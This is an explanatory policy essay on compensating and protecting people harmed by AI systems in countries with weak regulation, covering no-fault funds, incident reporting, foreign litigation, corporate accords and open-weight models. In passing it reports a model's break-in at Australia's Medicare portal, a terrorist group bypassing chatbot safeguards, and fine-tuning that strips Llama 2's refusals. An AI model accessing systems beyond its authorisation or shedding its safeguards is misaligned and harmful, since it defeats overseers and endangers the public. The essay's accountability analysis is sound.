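Compensation can be much faster if a family doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. COVAX, the international programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault fund in 2021 for 92 low- and middle-income economies. People left with a permanent impairment after a serious reaction to a COVAX vaccine, and the families of those who died after one, could apply without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. An outside company administered the claims, and donors funded the programme,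 initially through a levy of ten cents on each dose.

The fund's terms had drawbacks. Applicants needed medical evidence from a health professional, which is hardest to get where health professionals are scarce. Payments depended on the country's average income, so the same injury brought a smaller payment in a poorer country. Anyone who accepted a payment also gave up further claims over the injury, which is fair only if the person understands what a court might have awarded. A low number of applications to a fund like this may only mean that few people have heard of it.

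A chatbot fund could use a similar levy. If everyone injured receives a payment:

levy per answer = share of answers that injure someone × average payment

If one answer in 20,000 injures someone and the average payment is $2,000, the levy is ten cents per answer. That is more than twice the four cents per patient that Penda Health paid to run its AI tool in Nairobi. If the developer cuts injuries to one in 100,000, the levy falls to two cents. A fund that charges each developer according to its own record would reward safer products, as long as developers couldn't lower the charge by discouraging claims.

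A record of the conversation and a blood test would probably settle a claim about an overdose, but it would be much harder to prove that a child would have recovered if a chatbot had recognised meningitis a day earlier. Each parent should get a reference number for the conversation, so that no family has to prove years later that it took part, as the families in Kano had to.

### The overdose from report to repair

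On Monday, the mother asks the chatbot about the paracetamol syrup. Her bottle contains 100 milligrams per millilitre, but the chatbot calculates the dose for a weaker syrup with 100 milligrams per five millilitres, so the dose is five times too high.

On Wednesday, a hospital doctor finds that the child has liver damage, asks where the dose came from and rings the poison centre. The centre advises on treatment and alerts the clinic and the developer. That afternoon the clinic stops its chatbot from giving doses and refers those questions to a pharmacist. A nurse calls the 11 other families who asked about the same medicine that week. Two are giving too much, so she tells them to stop and go to hospital for a blood test.

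By Thursday the developer has saved the model version and the clinic's instructions and reproduced the mistake. It warns every clinic it knows is running a medicine chatbot on that model. The clinic's family fund pays the hospital bill without waiting to find out who was responsible.

A pharmacist from a university hospital investigates. She finds that the model tends to assume the syrup is the weaker one, and that it didn't ask for the strength on the label because the clinic had told it to keep answers short. The developer and the clinic therefore share the cost. The developer retrains the model to ask for the strength, and the pharmacist tests the new version with 200 questions in the local language before the clinic lets it give doses again.

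The developer sends the poison centre a first report on Friday and must complete it within 15 days of learning about the injury. The deadline would have been 10 days if the child had died. A summary without the family's name goes into a public register. The mother receives an explanation in her own language and an offer of compensation for the lasting damage. She can take the offer to the outside panel, or reject it and sue.

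The nurse's phone calls on Wednesday are probably the greatest improvement over the same case in a country with no reporting. They can happen only if the clinic has kept the parents' numbers and the doctor has asked one extra question.

### Where a private system fails

At almost every step, the clinic or the developer could have done less. Either could have classified the overdose as the mother's misunderstanding, since nobody can compel them to hand over the conversation. Outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account. At the October hearing in Australia, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That may well be true, but the Australian public can't check the transcripts.

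A developer can reduce this problem by giving the poison centre direct access to complaints and by paying the fund a year in advance. But the developer can still end the arrangement when money is short, unless contracts, investors or foreign courts give it a reason not to.

Many injured people will never complain because they don't know that an AI system was involved. The mother knew she was asking a chatbot, but a patient whose clinical officer followed an AI system's bad advice sees only the officer. A rejected borrower may get a letter that doesn't mention AI. Deployers should tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them and put the complaints number on the letter or prescription. This won't reach everyone, so the company should also check a random sample of cases.

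A written account of what went wrong helps a company's engineers, but lawyers for injured people can demand it in court and use it against the company. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, says this risk keeps companies from sharing incidents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability.

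That advice might get the syrup error fixed, but the family might never find out what had happened. A reasonable compromise is to publish short factual summaries, keep staff members' confidential reports out of them, and give each family the full record of its own case. Some lawsuits will follow. A company that has injured people through a fault it knew about should not be able to avoid lawsuits by keeping poor records.

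Honest reporting can make a careful company look dangerous. A developer that publishes 40 incidents may have a safer product than a competitor that publishes two but hardly looks for them. Buyers should ask how each company finds incidents and how quickly it corrects them before comparing totals.

### Early warnings for other countries

People elsewhere benefit when a country with no regulator starts to record incidents. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards of several AI models to help plan attacks. The models included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which people use worldwide, so other groups could exploit the same weaknesses.

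Iradukunda wants funders to support the African researchers, journalists and organisations best placed to notice such harms, and wants governments to share what they learn through the international network of AI safety institutes. Richer countries would themselves benefit from helping to pay for this. If the poison centre reports the syrup error, a developer can correct it before a Hausa-speaking parent in Berlin asks the same question.

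## What can hold a company to standards the local state does not enforce?

A binding contract with independent inspectors can hold companies to standards that the local state doesn't enforce, as one did for clothing brands in Bangladesh after 2013. AI developers have so far offered people abroad nothing similar. Courts and laws in a company's home country give those people some protection, but those in the United States now give less than they did when the Kano families sued Pfizer.

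### Bhopal and the choice of court

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India's government sued Union Carbide in New York on the victims' behalf and argued that Indian courts were not equipped for so large a case.

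Judge John Keenan sent the claims back to India in 1986 under forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. Most of the witnesses and records were in India. Keenan added that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism", although the Indian government had asked him to keep it. India had sought more than $3 billion, but Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million. The settlement came to less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people whose claims the Indian authorities eventually accepted.

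The family in the overdose case would face the same doctrine if it sued the chatbot's developer in California. The child, the hospital and the clinic are abroad, but the engineers and the records of how they tested the model are probably in California. A developer might also have trouble arguing that a California court is inconvenient if its terms of service send disputes there. Meta says in the Kenyan lawsuit that Facebook's terms do this.

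### The end of a route through American courts

The Kano families relied on the Alien Tort Statute, and a lawsuit like theirs would now fail. The US Supreme Court has narrowed the statute in a series of decisions. In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians accused oil companies of helping soldiers attack their villages, and the Court barred claims over violations outside the United States. In *Jesner* (2018), it barred suits against foreign corporations under the statute. In *Nestlé* (2021), six people from Mali said traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire. The Court held that general business decisions made in the United States were not enough to support a claim under the statute.

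The US Supreme Court most recently narrowed the Alien Tort Statute in June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Followers of the Falun Gong religious movement said Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let the Chinese government identify and arrest them. A six-justice majority ruled that courts may not create any new claims under the statute, because only Congress may do that and such claims can disrupt foreign policy. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* notes that three historical claims survive. They cover piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and breaches of safe conduct, so a patient or a protester could not use them.

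The Court also held that a separate law on torture does not cover companies or people who assist the torturer. A developer that sells face recognition to a police force known for torture is therefore unlikely to be liable under either statute. Victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but they may have to overcome the doctrine that a New York court used to dismiss the Bhopal victims' claims.

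### The test in Vedanta

British courts have become more open to such claims. More than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the London-based mining company Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary over pollution from a copper mine, and the UK Supreme Court let the case proceed in *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019). The Court thought Zambia was the natural place for a trial, but it allowed the case in England because the villagers were very poor and there was a real risk that they could not find the money or the experienced lawyers they needed in Zambia. India had earlier made a similar argument in a New York court and lost.

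Under the test in *Vedanta*, whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people injured by its subsidiary depends on how far the parent used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the harmful operation. Owning the subsidiary is not enough. A parent may owe the duty if it issues a flawed safety policy that its subsidiary follows, or if it trains the subsidiary's staff and checks their work. It may also owe the duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries but doesn't, because it has then abandoned a responsibility it said it had accepted.

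In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta sued over oil pollution. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that issuing group-wide standards could never in itself create a duty. Like the Vedanta ruling, this one decided only that the claimants had an arguable case. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability. The Nigerian communities began their claims about a decade ago and do not expect a full trial until 2027. But such claims can succeed. In November 2025 the High Court in London found the mining company BHP liable for the collapse of a Brazilian dam that had killed 19 people ten years earlier.

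*Vedanta* applied the ordinary rules of negligence, which are not limited to parent companies, so they could also cover a developer that does not own the clinic using its model. In 2021 the Court of Appeal let a widow sue a British company that had arranged the sale of an old tanker. Her husband had fallen to his death while dismantling the ship in a dangerous yard in Bangladesh. A developer that can change a model overnight, or cut off any clinic, arguably has more control than that company had. Finding a defendant in Britain is difficult, because most leading developers apart from Google DeepMind are based elsewhere. English courts also regained wider powers to send cases abroad when Britain left the EU's rules on jurisdiction.

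### When a promise becomes a liability

*Vedanta* gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against public promises. Suppose one developer announces that trained staff review every medical complaint worldwide within two days, but employs nobody who reads Hausa. A second developer neglects complaints just as badly but announces nothing. Injured Hausa speakers can use the first developer's announcement against it in court, which leaves it in a worse legal position than the second.

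Laws and customers can make it harder for a company to stay silent about its standards. California already requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, and a hospital can refuse to buy from a company that won't explain how it handles complaints. A company can also make a smaller promise and keep it, such as answering complaints in English and Hausa within five working days. Silence doesn't fully protect a company anyway, because its duty can come from the control it exercises in practice as well as from what it says publicly.

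Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose false promises mislead consumers abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. It can also seek compensation for those consumers. But the commission chooses its own cases, so a patient in Lagos can't make it take hers. The power expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

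### The EU's due diligence directive

A statute can impose duties on a company that has made no promises. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and some of their business partners, and then to prevent or end it. The EU cut the directive back sharply in February 2026 (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I*, 2026).

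| | Directive of 2024 | After the 2026 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Lawsuits by injured people | EU-wide right | Each member state decides |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
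| Ending a harmful business relationship | Required as a last resort | Not required |

Companies need not comply with the directive until July 2029. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of 2,907 companies that meet the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU, so the directive can cover large American technology companies.

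The directive would probably still do little for a patient in Lagos. A company first looks for problems in information that is already reasonably available, then examines only the most likely and severe harms. Dosing errors in Yoruba may never show up in that information if nobody has tested for them. The directive also covers business partners that distribute a product but not customers that use it, so it probably wouldn't cover the clinic. An injured patient would have to rely on national law to sue. France has allowed such lawsuits since 2017 under its own due diligence statute.

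The European Commission has also dropped its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped injured people obtain evidence and prove what had caused their injury. It did so because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

### Selling abroad what is banned at home

The EU's AI Act does not stop a European company from exporting a system that it may not sell at home. For example, the Act bans most AI systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, but the ban covers only putting such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it in the EU. A company in Paris could therefore sell one to schools in Peru. It could also develop the system in Paris, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*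 (2026) shows that this exemption is still in the text as amended in July 2026.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to apply the bans to European companies' sales outside the EU, but the final Act left this out. It is still unclear whether the bans cover online services sold abroad. If the Paris company ran the system on its own servers and sent the scores to Peru, lawyers could argue that it was using a banned system inside the EU.

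Export controls can prevent some harmful sales. Since 2021 European companies have needed a licence to export unlisted cyber-surveillance tools if they know the buyer intends to use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. These controls apply to tools for covert surveillance, so they could stop some sales to a secret police force but would be unlikely to apply to an openly installed classroom camera. The AI Act's other duties may also have no effect outside Europe, since a company can often prepare its compliance documents for European customers alone.

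### The Sullivan Principles

Companies have sometimes agreed among themselves to do more than a host country required. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia and a director of General Motors, drew up six principles for American companies in apartheid South Africa. The companies were to desegregate their canteens and toilets, pay Black and white workers equally, train and promote Black staff, and help with housing and schools. Some of these measures defied local law and custom.

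Twelve companies signed the Sullivan Principles at first, and more than a hundred eventually did. They reported on their own progress to an American consultancy, which graded them. A bad grade could embarrass a company and put off some investors, but no worker could enforce the principles. In 1984 Sullivan expanded them to include lobbying against apartheid, and in 1985 he gave the South African government two years to abolish it. When the deadline passed in 1987, he abandoned the code and urged American companies to leave.

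Many Black employees of these companies got better pay and training. But American companies employed only a small part of South Africa's workforce, and integrating their canteens didn't give Black South Africans the vote. In 1986 the US Congress, no longer satisfied with voluntary measures, passed a sanctions law that made a similar code compulsory for American employers of more than 25 people in South Africa.

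### The Bangladesh accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for foreign brands. Private auditors had visited factories in the building but had not examined its structure. Within weeks, brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 companies eventually joined.

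The brands paid for independent engineers, who published what they found in each factory. Each brand had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, which they did twice in 2016. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

By 2020 the engineers had carried out more than 38,000 inspections at about 1,600 factories, and the factories had repaired more than 90 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections. Repairs were slow, however, and fewer than 200 factories had completed all of them when the first contract ended in 2018. In 2017 a boiler, which the engineers were not responsible for checking, exploded at one of the factories and killed 13 people.

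The accord achieved more partly because it had an easier task. An engineer can see whether a factory has a fire door, and a brand can pay for one, whereas no group of employers could abolish apartheid. But the accord's design also mattered. Sullivan's companies reported on their own conduct and lost little if they fell short. In Bangladesh, outside engineers decided whether a building was safe, and a factory owner who ignored them could lose most of his customers. The unions had helped write the contract and could enforce it, so the brands could not quietly drop it when public attention faded.

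### What AI companies have promised

AI companies' record on voluntary promises is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies against the commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so a company may have done more than it published, but outsiders cannot know.

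Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the newest promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of these practices.

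The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

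| | Sullivan Principles | Bangladesh accord | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding contract | Voluntary |
| Who checks | A consultancy, from companies' own reports | Independent engineers | An auditor each company hires |
| Who judges the results | The consultancy | Engineers, with unions and brands overseeing them | A committee of the company's board |
| Cost of failing | A bad grade | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | None stated |

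An auditor hired by the company may find serious faults, but it also has a reason to keep its client happy. A certificate can mean little. In August 2012 auditors certified a clothing factory in Karachi under a respected labour standard. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

People outside the United States could benefit incidentally from the White House accord. Its controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If they work, they could prevent another break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. But controls on hacking won't stop a model from giving the wrong dose when it answers in Yoruba, and the published commitments don't give a patient injured by that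 error anyone to complain to.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposes a broader "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies. It is still only a proposal, and G20 agreements normally have no enforcement mechanism. Its value to people abroad would depend on whether developers had to disclose an incident to the country where it happened or only to their own government.

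Many of the countries with the most at stake have had little part in writing international rules. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI was open to non-member states, but Schwab and colleagues note that none of the eleven that negotiated it was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for it as observers in 2025, after the text was final. Oweke would like the United Nations to broker agreements, since every country has a seat there, and thinks these could eventually lead to enforceable law.

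### What a buyer can put in a contract

A government without an AI law can still set standards through its contracts. A health ministry buying a chatbot can require the supplier to provide test results in local languages, report any serious injury within 72 hours, give access to an inspector the ministry chooses, and accept the jurisdiction of local courts. Chile has no general AI law, but its public purchasing agency has published standard tender terms for AI projects that cover matters such as transparency and discrimination.

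The contract also needs a penalty larger than what the supplier would save by breaking it. Suppose the ministry pays $2 million a year and holds back 10 percent until a local hospital confirms that the complaints line works. If the line costs $190,000 a year to run, a supplier that closes it saves $190,000 but loses $200,000. If the ministry held back only 5 percent, the supplier would gain $90,000 by closing the line.

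Small countries have less power to insist on such terms, but they can buy together, as countries in the Americas have long done with vaccines. Donors and lenders have influence too. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, requires its clients to meet its own environmental and social standards even where local law is weaker. It also has an office that takes complaints from people its projects harm. A foundation that pays for AI in clinics could do the same.

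In a country without an AI law, a purchasing contract is probably the best protection for patients, because the health ministry can stop paying a company that violates it. But the contract covers only what the ministry buys. A private clinic would need its own contract, and someone who uses a chatbot at home has only the developer's terms of service. A contract also won't protect protesters from the police when the police are the customer.

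A wider AI accord would need several large buyers acting together, because individual clinics would be too small to put pressure on a developer. In Bangladesh, the brands could make demands of factories because they placed the orders. The buyers of medical chatbots are ministries, donors and hospital chains, and they could agree to buy only from developers that accept independent testing in local languages, publish the results and submit disputes to arbitration. Patients' and nurses' associations could also sign and help enforce the contract, as the unions did in Bangladesh.

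### Open-weight models

Much of this fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't see how people use downloaded copies, correct every copy, or cut off a user who does harm. If 300 clinics have downloaded a model and only 90 have left an email address, the developer can send a warning about the syrup error only to those 90, and each must still install the correction.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues further trained a Meta model for less than $200, which reduced its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests to about 1 percent. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and then sue someone who may be anonymous and live in another country.

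These models are also especially useful where institutions are weak. A clinic can run one without a reliable internet connection and keep patients' records on its own computer. No foreign company can withdraw the model or raise its price. Researchers can examine it without permission, which allowed Oppong and colleagues to measure refusal in Hausa and Twi. A rule that treated every open release as irresponsible would take these benefits away from the people with the fewest alternatives.

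A developer can't take back a model once its parameters are published, so most of its duty comes before release. It should test the model in the languages it advertises and publish the error rates for each. It should also test what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, for example, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. If such a test shows that a model could help someone cause mass deaths, the developer should not publish the parameters, because no later safeguard can make up for the mistake.

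For ordinary errors such as wrong doses, the case for withholding a model is much weaker, and careful use can prevent most of the harm. The deployer has to do most of that work, because when a clinic runs its own copy, only the clinic can keep logs, phone parents or switch the chatbot off. The clinic should repeat its tests after any further training, because training the model to write better Hausa could weaken its refusals. Many clinics lack the staff for this, so hospitals might share one tested copy and one person responsible for updates. The developer can help by keeping a public list of known faults and an address where anyone can report a new one.

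Hardly any country's law places such duties on the developer. In the jurisdictions they mapped outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. They also found that prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm, which is too late for a model that nobody can recall.

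### Making way for a local regulator

Company rules are a substitute for regulation, and a country may later want a regulator of its own. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers that Schwab and colleagues found. When such a law takes effect, a company should generally follow the new authority's judgement on the risks and benefits to that country's people, even where it would have chosen differently. If Nigeria's authority examines the evidence and lets chatbots give children's doses without a pharmacist, a developer should not keep requiring one merely because its head office prefers it. It can still ask parents to read out the label, because that does not overrule the authority. It should also keep refusing to help with persecution, whatever the new law permits.

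A law may come into force long before anyone can apply it, as happened with factory safety in Bangladesh. The government wanted to take over from the accord in 2018, and a court ordered the accord's office to close. In April 2019 four labour rights groups examined the government's inspection records and concluded that its agencies were not ready. After a long dispute, a new Bangladeshi body controlled jointly by factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020. The owners had never had a seat in the accord, and many had resented foreigners deciding which factories could stay open. But their seat in the new body also gave them a say in how strictly their own factories would be inspected.

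A better test for a handover is whether the new authority can handle complaints. If it has two employees and no telephone line, the company should keep taking complaints and send the authority copies. The company can stop once the authority has shown for some months that it answers complaints and acts on them. The company should then hand over its register of past incidents, so the authority doesn't have to discover the same faults again.

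Companies may also use their own rules to argue that no regulator is necessary. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that clean up just enough to make a new law not worth campaigning for. They found that American companies had cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests that the companies were responding partly to the threat of regulation. Without that threat, a company has less reason to keep its promises. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the White House accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

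A developer in a country with no AI law might be tempted to make the same argument and tell parliament that its complaints line had solved the problem. Legislators should ask who can see the complaints and what happens if the company closes the line. A developer that doesn't want to obstruct a future regulator can write into its agreement with the poison centre that its own scheme ends once a capable authority exists. It can also promise not to cite the scheme when it lobbies against creating one.
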